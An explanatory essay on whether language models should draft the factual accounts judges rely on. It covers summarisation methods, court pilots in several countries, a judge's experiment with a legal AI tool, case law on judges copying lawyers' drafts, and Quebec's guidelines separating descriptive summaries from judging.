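# Should language models be allowed to draft the factual narrative a factfinder relies on?

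## How an account of the facts reaches the person who decides

Most legal disputes raise the questions of what happened and how the law applies to it. The factfinder is the person or body that decides what happened. That decision has to be based on the record, meaning the evidence and transcripts in the case, which is often too long for anyone to read closely. Lawyers, clerks and police officers therefore condense it into factual narratives, which are connected accounts of what happened, and the factfinder reads these before the full record or in place of it. In the last few years, courts and lawyers have begun to use large language models to write some of these narratives. These models, the software behind ChatGPT and Claude, generate text from patterns in a large body of earlier writing.

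Judges, lawyers and scholars disagree about whether language models should draft the factual narrative a factfinder relies on. Some would allow it as long as a judge checks the draft and takes responsibility for the result. Others want people to write the entire account. A third group would let software find and order the evidence but have people write the narrative. It helps to compare these positions with how facts reached decision-makers before this software existed, because people also lose information when they condense evidence.

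### Who finds the facts

In a jury trial, the judge instructs the jurors on the law and the jurors find the facts. They hear the witnesses in person, and in most criminal trials they return a verdict without reasons, so nobody learns which version of events they accepted. Even jurors receive evidence that others have selected and arranged. Lawyers pick the witnesses and tell the story in their opening and closing speeches. In England and Wales, the judge also sums up the evidence before the jury retires, which American judges seldom do.

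In a bench trial, a judge without a jury decides what the evidence has proved and records it as findings of fact. American appeal courts overturn these findings only for clear error, so mistakes in them tend to remain. Tribunals handle particular fields, such as tax, immigration or employment, with a specialist judge or a small panel, and they decide many cases from documents alone. Arbitrators, who are private decision-makers chosen and paid by the parties, usually take most of a witness's evidence as a written statement, which a lawyer has often helped to draft. Courts rarely reopen arbitrators' findings.

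The pressure to condense case files comes mostly from caseloads. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of courts in Brazil, China and the United States, puts Brazil's caseload at about 83.8 million active proceedings in 2023. The average Brazilian judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or about 8.6 final rulings per working day, in addition to issuing interim orders. That is roughly one final ruling an hour, which does not leave enough time to read a thousand-page file.

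### One answer, from the witness to the judgment

Suppose a customer slips on water in a supermarket at 2:40 p.m. and sues. Much depends on whether the staff knew about the water in time to act. Before trial, a shop assistant gives a deposition, which is sworn testimony that a court reporter transcribes word for word. A lawyer asks when she first saw the water. She hesitates, glances at the supermarket's lawyer and answers, "Quarter past two, maybe. I'd just come off my break. I told Dan [the manager], or I was going to tell him. I'm pretty sure I told him."

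The transcript records what the witness said but not her hesitation or her glance. Many hearings don't produce a transcript promptly, and the judge works from notes taken while the witness talks, which already leave things out. Courts have started to use software at this stage. *Justice Transcribe in Courts*, from the UK Ministry of Justice's Justice AI Unit, describes a pilot that replaces judges' manual notes with live AI transcription and turns the evidence into structured case notes. The pilot sites include the Immigration and Asylum Chamber. The unit reports that preparing decisions takes less time but gives no error rates.

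Next, a paralegal for the injured customer summarizes the 250-page deposition in ten pages. The entry for this answer is "Saw water approx. 2:15; told manager (112:4–11)," with a pinpoint citation to the exact page and lines. The entry is defensible, but it omits the witness's doubt. The shop's lawyer could write from the same lines that the witness "does not clearly recall reporting the water." Both summaries are partisan, and each side has a strong incentive to expose the slant in the other's.

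A law clerk, a lawyer who works for the judge, then reads both sides' papers, perhaps looks up the cited lines, and prepares a memo. The parties usually don't see the memo, so they can't correct it. A draft finding based on the memo reads, "At about 2:15 an employee noticed the water and notified the manager." (Some American judges skip this work by asking each side for proposed findings and adopting much of the winner's text.) The judge then holds that the shop had known of the danger for twenty-five minutes and done nothing.

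Each writer in this chain worked mainly from the previous writer's text and made a cut that a busy colleague would have approved. Nobody invented anything, but the account no longer includes "I was going to tell him", which may decide the case.

### How a language model condenses a long record

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The largest windows now hold a few thousand transcript pages, which is plenty for the supermarket case but far too little for a big commercial dispute with hundreds of thousands of documents. For longer records, developers rely on two methods, often together.

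One way to summarise a long record is to split it, summarise the parts, and then summarise the summaries. With a 3,000-page record, the software might make a hundred pieces of thirty pages each. The model writes a one-page summary of each piece, then condenses those hundred pages into five. If each round of summarising kept a given detail four times out of five, 64% of such details would reach the final version, and a third round would reduce that to 51%. These rates are only illustrative, and dates are probably more likely to survive than hedges.

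The larger problem is that the model summarises each piece without seeing the others. Suppose Dan testifies, six hundred pages later, that he was at the bank until three. That makes the shop assistant's "I was going to tell him" very important, but the remark looks like clutter within her own thirty pages, so the model drops it before the two summaries are combined. Splitting the transcript can also leave a piece opening with "he" when the name is on the previous page, or lead the model to merge two spills from the same afternoon, one by the freezers and one by the tills. A witness in a US federal case may also ask to review the transcript and list changes on a separate sheet. If the shop assistant changes 2:15 to 2:35 there, the correction is far from her original answer, and the summary may still show that the shop knew about the spill for twenty-five minutes instead of five.

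Developers reduce some of this by overlapping the pieces, or by having the model keep a running summary and revise it as it goes. But the model repeatedly rewrites the early material in a running summary and can gradually lose it.

The other method is retrieval-augmented generation. Software divides the record into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and gives the model only those passages, perhaps twenty of them, to write from. A question about when staff noticed the water may well miss Dan's trip to the bank, because that passage never mentions water. The model can then write a fluent paragraph in which every citation is accurate but the decisive fact is missing. It can also join passages that it receives side by side but that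 come from different days or witnesses. Researchers quoted in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) observe that deciding what to retrieve can be hard in legal work. They were referring to case law, but testimony seems no easier.

Language models choose their words by sampling from probabilities, so the same request can produce different text each time, as Ferrari and colleagues point out. Two clerks would also write different accounts.

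Vendors mainly address these problems by checking drafts against their sources. Shlomo Klapper, founder of Learned Hand, a start-up that sells an AI system only to courts, presents the system in KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) as one that judges can verify for themselves, because it checks every sentence of a draft order against cited sources. This should catch many hallucinations, meaning statements that the source does not support. But it cannot detect that the draft leaves out Dan's trip to the bank, because there is no sentence about the trip to check.

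### Four products

The term "AI summary" covers at least four products, which differ in how much of the narrative the software writes. The assistant's testimony would look different in each.

| Product | What the factfinder would read | What the drafter has settled |
|---|---|---|
| Search result | Her full answer at 112:4–11, and other passages about the spill | Which passages to show, and in what order |
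| Timeline | "2:15, employee sees water. 2:40, customer falls." | Which events count, and one time for each |
| Witness summary | "She saw the water at about 2:15 and believes she told the manager." | What matters in her evidence, and how sure she was |
| Draft findings | "The shop knew of the water from 2:15 and failed to act." | Whom to believe, and what follows from it |

A search result gives the reader the witness's own words, while draft findings give the reader a conclusion to accept or resist. The two forms in between are harder to classify. Making a timeline involves interpretation as well as sorting, because someone has to turn "quarter past two, maybe" into 2:15, and placing the two entries one above the other already suggests neglect.

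### Where courts use these tools in 2026

The best figures on American judges' use of AI come from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. In December 2025 they emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal judges in the courts they studied, and 112 replied. More than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so daily or weekly. The most common use was legal research, at 30.0%, followed by document review, including searching documents and asking questions about them, at 15.5%. Preparing timelines and summarising text or audio were each below 10%. Two judges, 1.8% of those who answered the question, used AI to draft documents for filing in a case, such as orders and opinions.

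Federal judges report using AI for searching far more often than for drafting, but the survey's numbers are uncertain. Judges with strong views on AI may have been more or less likely than others to reply. The categories also overlap; for example, one judge listed "Summarize large documents" under "other." When Jaitley and colleagues grouped document review with timelines, summaries and analysis, 31.8% of judges reported at least one of these uses. Some judges said they did not know whether their staff, who write many of the first drafts, used AI at all. The survey left out state courts, which hear most American cases.

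Individual judges have been more specific. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, told Wu (2026), in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, that AI instantly builds him a timeline from court filings that would take a clerk 30 minutes to an hour. He said that for a motion to decide an age discrimination case without a trial, he would upload all the evidence, including deposition transcripts, and ask for any statement that appears discriminatory. The ABA Journal reports that Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana appeal judge, uses AI to search case records and summarise testimony, with citations to the record. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, uses it for timelines and for transcript summaries before settlement conferences.

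These uses mostly come before or after a trial. A judge who rules on a motion like the one Rodriguez described does not formally find facts, and decides only whether there is a real factual dispute to try. But if the software misses a passage that shows such a dispute, the case could end without a trial.

Court pilots go further towards drafting. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, began testing Learned Hand's system in February 2026. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) reports that the contract is worth about $314,000 and that six judges and their research attorneys have the tool. David Slayton, the court's executive officer, said they mainly use it to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. That last use is hard to reconcile with Learned Hand's March press release, in which Slayton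 had limited any use of AI to "administrative or research support." The court told CalMatters that it tests the tool on motions it has already decided, although the contract allows live cases. In Riverside County, seven attorneys are trying the same product under a $10,000 agreement, chiefly for research memos, and the court says they do not draft tentative rulings with it.

The public evidence for Michigan is thinner and comes from the company that sells the tool. Learned Hand (2025) announced a contract with the state's Supreme Court after a pilot in which users compared the tool's output with the court's own work from past cases. By May 2026 the company had not published results from its tests for accuracy and bias, so outsiders can't judge how good the output is.

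Brazil's courts have built their own systems. The Supreme Court launched MARIA in December 2024. Correio da Manhã (2024) reported that it drafts headnotes summarising a justice's vote and helps with the *relatório* in appeals, the part of a Brazilian judgment that recounts the claims and the course of the case. In a University of Brasília study of the headnotes, Burgos found that staff using MARIA critically review a machine's draft instead of writing the whole text. The Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the highest court for ordinary federal law, has a system called STJ Logos. In its own report, the STJ lists Logos among the measures against a backlog of 138,158 cases awaiting a first judgment in October 2024. Rio de Janeiro's state court has built an assistant called Assis.

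England's plans for the Crown Court, which tries serious crime, are at an earlier stage. Ministers announced in June 2026 that AI assistants would summarise documents and analyse case material for judges but would take no part in decisions. New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) described the technology as "yet to be developed."

British tax judge Christopher McNall used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise the parties' papers in the First-tier Tribunal case *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), a dispute over which documents the tax authority had to hand over. He treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He wrote that the case suited this method because he was deciding it on paper, had heard no evidence and did not have to judge anyone's honesty. He also said that judges have no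 general duty to describe such preparatory work, but he chose to do so. The Los Angeles and Riverside courts' policies call for disclosure only when AI has written an entire document. Under these policies, a judge could edit a model's account of the facts and issue it in a ruling without having to tell the parties that a model drafted it.

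## The case for letting models draft while the judge answers for the result

Judges who welcome language models tend to worry less than critics about undisclosed drafts, because they think who signs a ruling matters more than who typed it. A judge answers for every sentence of a decision, including those a clerk wrote or a lawyer supplied, and these judges see a language model as another drafter. Supporters add that courts badly need the help, because cases now produce more paper than judges can read and parties wait longer for rulings as a result.

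Summarising a trial record can take weeks. *Judging AI* (Rodriguez, 2025) cites the usual estimate that an experienced lawyer or paralegal needs an hour to summarise about 25 pages of deposition testimony. Rodriguez heard one voting-rights trial whose transcript ran to more than 5,000 pages. Summarising it at that rate would take 200 hours, not counting the exhibits, and his own clerks and interns were slower.

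AI is also making case files longer. At a London event covered in Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026), High Court judge James Mellor said that Craig Wright, whose claim to have invented bitcoin Mellor rejected in 2024, had "clearly" used AI to draft a 700-page witness statement a week before trial, and later filed 900 pages of grounds for appeal. British minister Sarah Sackman made the related point that big law firms already use the latest AI and courts can't stay "stuck in the analogue age" (Rose, *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister*, 2026).

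Sir Geoffrey Vos, who was Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales until the autumn of 2026, links speed to fairness. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, a speech to Scotland's Judicial Institute, Vos (2026) argued that AI would deliver justice faster and "at more proportionate cost." He said the English court system took shape in 1873 to serve a wealthy few, while people now expect it to serve everyone, and he estimates that some 15 million people in England and Wales have a civil dispute each year. Delay can also weaken the evidence. The shop assistant who says "quarter past two, maybe" a few months after the accident will probably remember less after three years.

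Sir Colin Birss, who succeeded Vos as Master of the Rolls, said it would be "obviously ridiculous" for a judge to blame the AI for citing a case that doesn't exist. Rodriguez finds it odd that people trust American judges with life-and-death decisions but not with the choice of a drafting tool, even though a judge who uses one carelessly risks reversal and embarrassment.

But few of these judges would let a model write the whole account. Birss told the London audience that he uses AI to check judgments he has already written, and that he knew of no judge who had used it to write an entire one. Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, similarly says in Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* that AI is valuable for summarising large volumes of material, but that people must do the judging.

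Vos expects machines to go further and decide many routine cases, at first only where the parties agree. He would allow this only after legislation and a "mature and careful debate", and would require people's fully informed consent before they give up a human decision. He also warned that courts with large backlogs may adopt machine decisions without considering whether they suit the type of case. Although these conditions formally cover only machine decisions, a draft finding that the shop knew about the water already settles whom to believe. If the judge merely approves it, the parties have received something close to a machine's decision without agreeing to one.

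The judge's signature settles who is to blame once someone finds a mistake. It protects the parties only if the judge checks the draft properly or someone else can spot the error afterwards. Factual errors are hard for outsiders to spot, because a judgment that leaves out a piece of testimony reads much like one from a case where that testimony was never given.

### A judge tests a model against his own staff

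*La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott* was a good case for Rodriguez to test how much of this work a model could do. Advocacy groups, voters and an election official had challenged about two dozen provisions of S.B. 1, a 2021 Texas election law. Rodriguez heard about 80 witnesses, received nearly 1,000 exhibits and, with no jury, had to write the findings of fact himself. He loaded the testimony, the exhibits, his earlier orders and the parties' briefs and proposed findings into a retrieval-augmented system from Merlin, which sells software for searching legal documents.

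Rodriguez first compared Merlin's description of curbside voting with an intern's. In curbside voting, an election worker brings the ballot out to a voter who can't easily enter the polling place. Merlin drew on several witnesses and answered within seconds. The intern worked from one witness's testimony on one day, which Rodriguez mentions in fairness to him. Rodriguez found the intern's text more focused and thought it would have been more useful in a draft opinion. He used Merlin's text to explore the evidence, clicking through its citations to the transcript.

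The two summaries, which he prints with light edits, also leave different impressions of curbside voting. The intern's makes it seem slow, because it includes the wait for a worker, the oath that a voter's private helper must sign under S.B. 1, and a witness's evidence that the whole process may take "upwards of 45 minutes." Merlin's longer answer omits all of this and makes curbside voting seem routine, covering its availability across Texas, the training of election workers and the security of the ballots. Some of the difference must come from the intern's single witness, whose experience may have been unusual. Still, the 45-minute estimate was in the material that Merlin searched, and a judge who read only Merlin's answer would not have known about it.

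Rodriguez then asked for a draft ruling on a single claim, that S.B. 1's restriction on paid canvassing in the presence of mail-in ballots violated the First Amendment. The model inside Merlin, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote 1,685 summaries of everything he had uploaded and used them to produce a 12-page draft. Only two or three pages were relevant. The rest dealt with other provisions and with parties who had not challenged this one, including some who were no longer in the case.

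He thinks much of this comes from how lawyers question witnesses. A witness from a civil rights group would talk about canvassing, then about other parts of the law and their effect on particular groups of voters, and nobody said which legal claim each answer supported. People who had sat through the trial could sort the answers by claim, but the transcript had no labels to help the model do so.

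Rodriguez also suspects that Merlin adopted the plaintiffs' legal standard simply because they had filed more briefs than the defendants. He had chosen the same standard himself, so the draft was not wrong on this point. But if he is right about the reason, a party could influence a model's draft by filing more briefs.

For his second attempt he dropped the legal analysis and asked only for findings of fact. He named the plaintiffs and the section of the law, listed the topics to cover and asked for as many citations to testimony as possible. Merlin produced ten pages, which impressed him. The first draft had contained little more than statements that groups "express concerns." The second included findings that a teachers' union had cut back its canvassing in favour of texts, letters and phone calls, and that a state official could not say how close two people had to be for their interaction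 to count as "in-person."

Much of the improvement came from what Rodriguez already knew. He ran both prompts after publishing his findings on the claim, which kept the model's text out of his ruling, and he left the ruling out of the upload to avoid biasing the test. But he still wrote the second prompt knowing the answer. He asked for "factual conclusions showing how" the section had limited the plaintiffs' speech and outreach. This presupposed that it had limited them, which was one of the things the trial had to decide. He included no heading for evidence that the groups had carried on as before. A judge who gave the same instruction before making up his mind would receive a well-cited version of the plaintiffs' case.

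Although the better draft is detailed, it also needs close reading. Two of the examples Rodriguez quotes attribute a group's retreat to S.B. 1 in general, although he had asked about one section of it. And because he had uploaded the plaintiffs' proposed findings, Merlin may have taken some of its best examples from those the plaintiffs' lawyers had already selected.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models would probably stick to the point better, but they would still have to work from the judge's instructions. Rodriguez concludes that judges must know their cases well to write useful prompts, and he says he does not currently use generative AI to draft any order or findings that he files. His experiment gives good support for using a model to locate testimony, but less for letting one draft the facts for a judge who hasn't yet absorbed them, which is the situation long records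 create.

### What 1,559 Pakistani judges did with an assistant

The best evidence that AI can reduce delay comes from Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 30 in England and Wales. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built an assistant called JudgeGPT for the country's trial courts and tested it with 1,559 judges in 118 courts. The average judge in the study decided 115 cases a month and spent 16.2 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments, or about 37 minutes per case.

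The researchers randomly assigned the judges to three arms:

| Arm | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use the tool in judicial work |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

Access alone had little effect. Judges with targeted training sent about 212 more prompts than the control group, while those who took the general course sent about 25 more. In a district with the median share of trained judges, around 20%, courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year than they would have with no trained judges, a gain of 6.3% over the average. Appeals per thousand resolved cases fell by less than 1%. The trained judges did not report longer hours, and the courts saved an estimated $10 or more for every dollar they spent on the tool.

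Mehmood and colleagues estimated the 6.3% by comparing changes across districts where more or fewer judges had received the tool and targeted training in March 2024. They compared districts rather than the three arms because Pakistan publishes case totals by district, not by judge. The estimate held up in their statistical checks, including one that excluded each region in turn, but it is surprisingly large. If all the extra cases came from the trained fifth of judges, each would have had to resolve about 30% more, yet judges in the targeted arm averaged only about five prompts a week over the first 40 weeks. The tool may have helped in ways that prompt counts miss, or something else may have contributed to the increase.

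Even if the whole gain is real, the trial has limited bearing on who should draft the facts. JudgeGPT searched 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes, not the evidence, though a judge could paste in material from a case. Nearly 60% of prompts asked it to explain law, procedure or legal concepts. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the conclusion or the output and wanted help to write, edit or format it. In another fifth, the judge handed over more of the work, such as assessing the right decision or writing an order with little input. After targeted training, judges used the tool more to improve and summarise text and less for open-ended legal questions, which they had been taught carried a higher risk of hallucination.

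The low appeal rate makes it less likely that judges rushed out very poor rulings, but it is a weak test of factual accuracy. Someone who loses because the judge overlooked testimony has to notice the omission, pay for an appeal and expect the next judge to care. Many people will give up at one of those steps. The researchers were also able to count only appeals within the trial-court system, and they expect to wait several years before they can study how often higher courts reverse the decisions.

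To measure writing quality, a GPT model compared opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training. The later opinion won about 59% of the time for judges with targeted training and 42% of the time for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who judged a sample blind agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, close to the 73.0% rate at which they agreed with each other. The criteria included clarity, legal reasoning and the presentation of relevant facts. But a judgment can present its facts clearly and still have them wrong. The opinions were compared with each other and not with the transcript, so an opinion would not be marked down for saying that the shop assistant saw the water at 2:15 when she had corrected the time to 2:35.

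A direct test would be to sample judgments from the trained and control groups and have lawyers check the stated facts against the case files. The checking would be slow, but the random assignment, which is usually the hard part, is already done.

### England's rule that the judge still reads the documents

England and Wales allow model summaries but try to keep the judge in direct contact with the evidence. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (October 2025) lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task, provided the judge takes care that the summary is accurate. It does not recommend using public chatbots for legal analysis. Judges are personally responsible for whatever goes out in their name, and they "must always read the underlying documents."

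Under this rule, the tool saves much less time than promised. A judge who reads the whole file can save time on writing, and perhaps on finding a passage again, but must still read the 200 hours of transcript. If the judge relies on the summary because the file is too long to read, the judge has broken the rule. Supporters therefore can't argue in the same case that the tool is needed because the record will go unread and that it is safe because the judge will read the record.

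Small cases avoid this problem, and the tax ruling in *VP Evans* was small in the sense that matters here, because McNall lists only five written submissions, with their enclosures, as what he had to consider. The ruling arose from eleven linked appeals with about £15 million at stake. He had AI summarise the submissions but did no legal research with it. He worked under the April 2025 version of the guidance and relied on a 2024 direction from the head of the tribunals that encourages judges to use any available tools to produce decisions quickly. According to Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling*, the ruling appears to be the first published UK decision of its kind.

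Details in the papers still mattered, even though McNall heard no witnesses. He doubted the tax authority's search partly because the taxpayers had eight documents for 2002 that were missing from its list, and he ordered a further search. A summary that left out those documents would have made the taxpayers' complaint look weaker without stating anything false. A judge has a fair chance of catching such an omission when there are only five submissions, but a much lower chance in a trial with 80 witnesses.

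The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary restated its approach in October 2026, promising in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* to adopt AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making." Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reported that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output in judicial work. Scottish Legal News' *England* adds that AI may not displace a judge's assessment of evidence, and that the judiciary has piloted AI for summarising and building chronologies.

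The ban on displacing the assessment of evidence is hard to apply to a summary. If the model summarizes the shop assistant's testimony as "believes she told the manager", it has already assessed how sure she was. A judge who has read her full answer can disagree with that assessment, but one who hasn't has no other assessment to rely on.

### Judges already copy other people's drafts

Rodriguez answers the fear that judges will accept a model's text without thinking by pointing out that lazy or overworked judges can already substitute the winning side's brief for their own research. Uncritical copying, he writes, "is not a sin exclusive to AI." Appeal courts in several countries have had to rule on such copying, so there is a human standard, though a fairly low one, to compare a model's draft against.

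The leading American case is *Anderson v. Bessemer City*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 1985. Phyllis Anderson had sued a North Carolina city for sex discrimination after it hired a man as its recreation director. The trial judge ruled for her in a short memorandum that gave his reasons, and asked her lawyer to draft fuller findings. The city objected to the draft at length. The judge then issued findings that drew on the lawyer's text but differed considerably from it in organisation and content. An appeal court, troubled by this procedure, examined the findings closely and overturned them. The Supreme Court restored Anderson's win. It criticised judges who adopt the winning side's proposed findings word for word, but held that even findings adopted this way are the court's own and that appeal judges may reverse them only for clear error.

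The English judge in *Crinion v IG Markets* copied far more, taking almost all of his judgment from the closing submissions of IG's barrister. IG had sued a father and son over debts on their trading accounts. According to The Irish Times' *Dublin father and son lose London appeal over share dealing losses*, the Court of Appeal found in 2013 that the judge had made only simple changes, some apparently for style. Lord Justice Underhill called this "thoroughly bad practice" but rejected the argument that the judge had not weighed the case for himself, and the Crinions lost their appeal. New Law Journal's *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013) summarises the ruling as allowing a judge to make extensive use of a lawyer's text with proper acknowledgement, as long as the judgment makes clear that the judge considered the other side's case and exercised independent judgment.

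Canada's Supreme Court considered a similar problem the same year in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre*, a case about a child who suffered brain damage at birth. Of the 368 paragraphs in the trial judge's reasons, 321 came almost word for word from the family's submissions, without attribution. The court said that copying on this scale was poor practice but did not by itself make the process unfair. The defendants had to show that a reasonable person, knowing all the circumstances, would conclude that the judge had not put his mind to the issues. They failed, partly because he had rejected some of the family's arguments. But passing this test did not mean he had decided the case correctly. On the merits, the court upheld liability against only one of the doctors and set aside the findings against the other defendants.

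Copying alone was not enough to overturn the decision in any of these cases. McNall used almost the same test in *VP Evans*, relying on a recent tax ruling for the principle that a decision must show the judge's "own independent judgment." If a judge adopted a model's account of the facts, added a few paragraphs on the losing side's arguments and signed the result, the decision would have a reasonable chance of surviving an appeal under these rulings. Supporters can fairly say that the law already tolerates heavy copying from a source with an open interest in the outcome.

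Critics of copied judgments have mostly worried about how the copying looks to the losing side. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Electronic plagiarism* (2013), a judge who copies one side's text appears not to have properly considered the other side's case. Chong, in *Justice Shortchanged*, argues that the other litigant is entitled to be indignant whatever the merits of the judgment, even if the judge acknowledges the source. A model that belongs to neither side might seem to remove this grievance, since the judge would not be using the opponent's words.

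But a party's draft comes with protections that a model's draft can lack. Everyone knows which side wrote it and can discount it. The city in *Anderson* could object to the proposed findings before the judge adopted them. The Crinions could compare their opponent's closing submissions with the judgment, and in *Cojocaru* the appeal judges could count the copied paragraphs. Sir Stephen Sedley, who sat in *Crinion*, remarked that computers had made this kind of copying very easy and just as easy to prove. If a judge copies from a model in private, the parties have no original to compare with the ruling and may not know that one exists.

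Supporters can reply that a law clerk's memo is also private and looks neutral. The clerk is the fairer comparison for a tool that only the judge uses, and it weakens the objection from secrecy because courts have long accepted memos that the parties never see. The comparison answers the worry about neutrality less well, because a clerk who reads a party's proposed findings knows that they are advocacy. Rodriguez gave Merlin both sides' proposed findings along with the testimony, and he later suspected that the side with more briefs had tilted the legal analysis. If the same thing happens with facts, a judge could adopt one party's account while believing it came from neither, and the other party would not get the chance to object, which the city had in *Anderson*.

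## The case for keeping the account of the facts in human hands

Some judges would object to a model's account of the facts even if the parties could read it, correct it and find every sentence true. They think that condensing the evidence is already part of deciding the case. The argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who summarises evidence has to decide what matters in it.
2. Deciding what matters is part of weighing the evidence.
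3. Weighing the evidence is the job of the judge or jury.
4. A judge or jury therefore can't hand the summary to anyone else, however accurate the result would be.

In the supermarket case, the shop assistant said she saw the water at about 2:15 and told Dan, but added that she may only have meant to tell him. Anyone summarizing her account must decide whether that doubt is important enough to include, since it gives the judge a reason to question her memory. Whoever cuts 250 pages to ten needs some idea of what the case is about to choose what to leave out.

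Quebec's courts accept most of this argument but reject its starting point, because they think a summary can report what a witness said, and in what order, without ranking any of it. A judge who follows the English guidance might instead accept that summarising involves choices but deny that these amount to weighing. Such a judge would reason that they will read the documents anyway and can restore whatever the summary left out, but this answer works only for short records.

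Hardly anyone denies that weighing evidence belongs to the judge or jury. Vos comes closest to denying it, since he expects machines to decide many routine cases where the law allows it and the parties agree.

Most critics attack the conclusion by pointing out that judges already rely on clerks' memos and lawyers' drafts. English jury trials are an even harder case for the argument, because the judge sums up the evidence but has no vote on the facts. If selecting evidence for a factfinder meant taking over the factfinder's job, every summing-up would take over the jury's. A defender can answer that the jurors have heard the witnesses themselves, that the judge tells them the facts are theirs to decide, and that lawyers for both sides can object. But this answer gives up the strict rule, because it implies that someone else may summarise the evidence if the factfinder knows it independently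 and the parties can correct the summary.

The argument is more convincing as a narrower rule that factfinders shouldn't depend on someone else's selection of evidence when they haven't taken in that evidence themselves. Even this rule would exclude much of what supporters hope to gain from models in very long cases.

### What better models would answer

The claim that summarising is judging differs from the claim that today's tools aren't good enough. Developers can reduce invented quotations, leaks of confidential data and slanted wording, although slanted wording may be harder for a reader to notice. The Slaw column *Canadian Courts and Generative AI* cites research in which ChatGPT wrote reference letters calling men "reputable" and women "warm" and "emotional". The columnist fears that similar language could enter a judge's summary of the facts and that human review might not remove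 it. A model that described men and women in the same way would address that fear, but not the objection that the judge should have written the summary.

People who defend restrictions often argue both that human involvement matters in itself and that the tools are risky. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, said in Lawyers Weekly's *Not a substitute* that the human element in the administration of justice is "a very, very fundamental consideration". He also described himself as cautious and spoke of a potential slippery slope. The human element would matter just as much if the tools were perfect, but there would be less reason for caution. Bell has promised to review his rules for lawyers often because the technology is changing, which suggests that risk explains a good part of them.

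Quebec's chief justices made the claim of principle more firmly when they announced their guidelines. In a press release, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), they wrote that generative AI can't do the work of judging, "même en partie" (even in part). They also gave practical reasons for caution: their courts have no approved, secure tool, and nobody can see clearly how the commercial ones work. A secure, well-tested system would remove much of the practical case, but their ban on letting software interpret disputed facts would presumably stay.

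### Quebec's attempt to separate describing from judging

In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec judgment cited case law that doesn't exist. The judgment was for more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case, and the defendants are appealing, according to National's *Where's the source for this?*. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI. The episode made the judiciary's work on rules more urgent, according to a Canadian Press report published by CFJC Today, *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026). But the alleged mistakes concerned the law, and someone could have caught them by looking up the cases, so they are weak evidence on whether a model should summarise testimony.

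The province's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts announced their common guidelines on 4 September. The full text, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, contains recommendations rather than binding rules, and its main limits are these:

| A judge may use generative AI to | A judge should not use it to |
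|---|---|
| Revise, rephrase or translate the judge's own text, except a draft judgment | Write any of the analysis or reasons in a decision |
| Locate information in a specific document | Decide which facts are relevant |
| Build a chronology from events the judge has already identified | Analyse or characterise the facts |
| Summarise testimony in strictly descriptive terms | Assess evidence or credibility |

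Software may help summarise by descriptive selection, which means reporting what someone said or wrote, and in what order, in a way that the judge can check against the source. Only the judge may make the normative selection of what is relevant, decisive or credible.

The distinction makes sense for a single answer. A tool could report that the shop assistant put the time at "quarter past two, maybe", said she had told Dan, corrected herself, and then said she was pretty sure she had told him. This summary is faithful because it leaves out almost nothing, but it is nearly as long as her answer. To reduce her whole deposition to ten pages, the tool would have to drop some answers, which means treating them as less relevant than the others. The more a summary condenses, the harder it is to call it purely descriptive. The rule on chronologies avoids this problem because the judge chooses the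 events before the software arranges them.

The courts' other conditions make even a descriptive summary hard to produce. Judges should not give a tool their notes on a current case, confidential or identifiable information, or, for now, recordings. A judge who wanted a summary of the shop assistant's evidence would need a transcript with the identifying details removed, and would then have to check the whole summary against it. The courts acknowledge that this checking can cancel out the time saved.

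In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), Toronto lawyer Dmitry Shniger objects to the guidelines. He agrees that judges shouldn't use AI to weigh evidence or write their reasons. But he complains that the courts list prohibitions and risks without showing judges how to use the tools well, so a judge will either abstain whenever it is unclear what is allowed or conclude that no use complies. He also calls the rule on descriptive summaries unworkable because it ignores what he considers AI's strength, which is pointing out inconsistencies.

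The complaint about form is slightly overstated, since the courts do list permitted tasks and attach an optional checklist for judges. His point about inconsistencies is better. A judge may apparently ask a tool to find where Dan says he was at 2:15. Asking which witnesses contradict the shop assistant is riskier, because the courts advise in the checklist against asking a tool to assess credibility or coherence. Yet a tool that displayed the conflicting passages would leave the judge to decide whom to believe, and might prevent a serious mistake.

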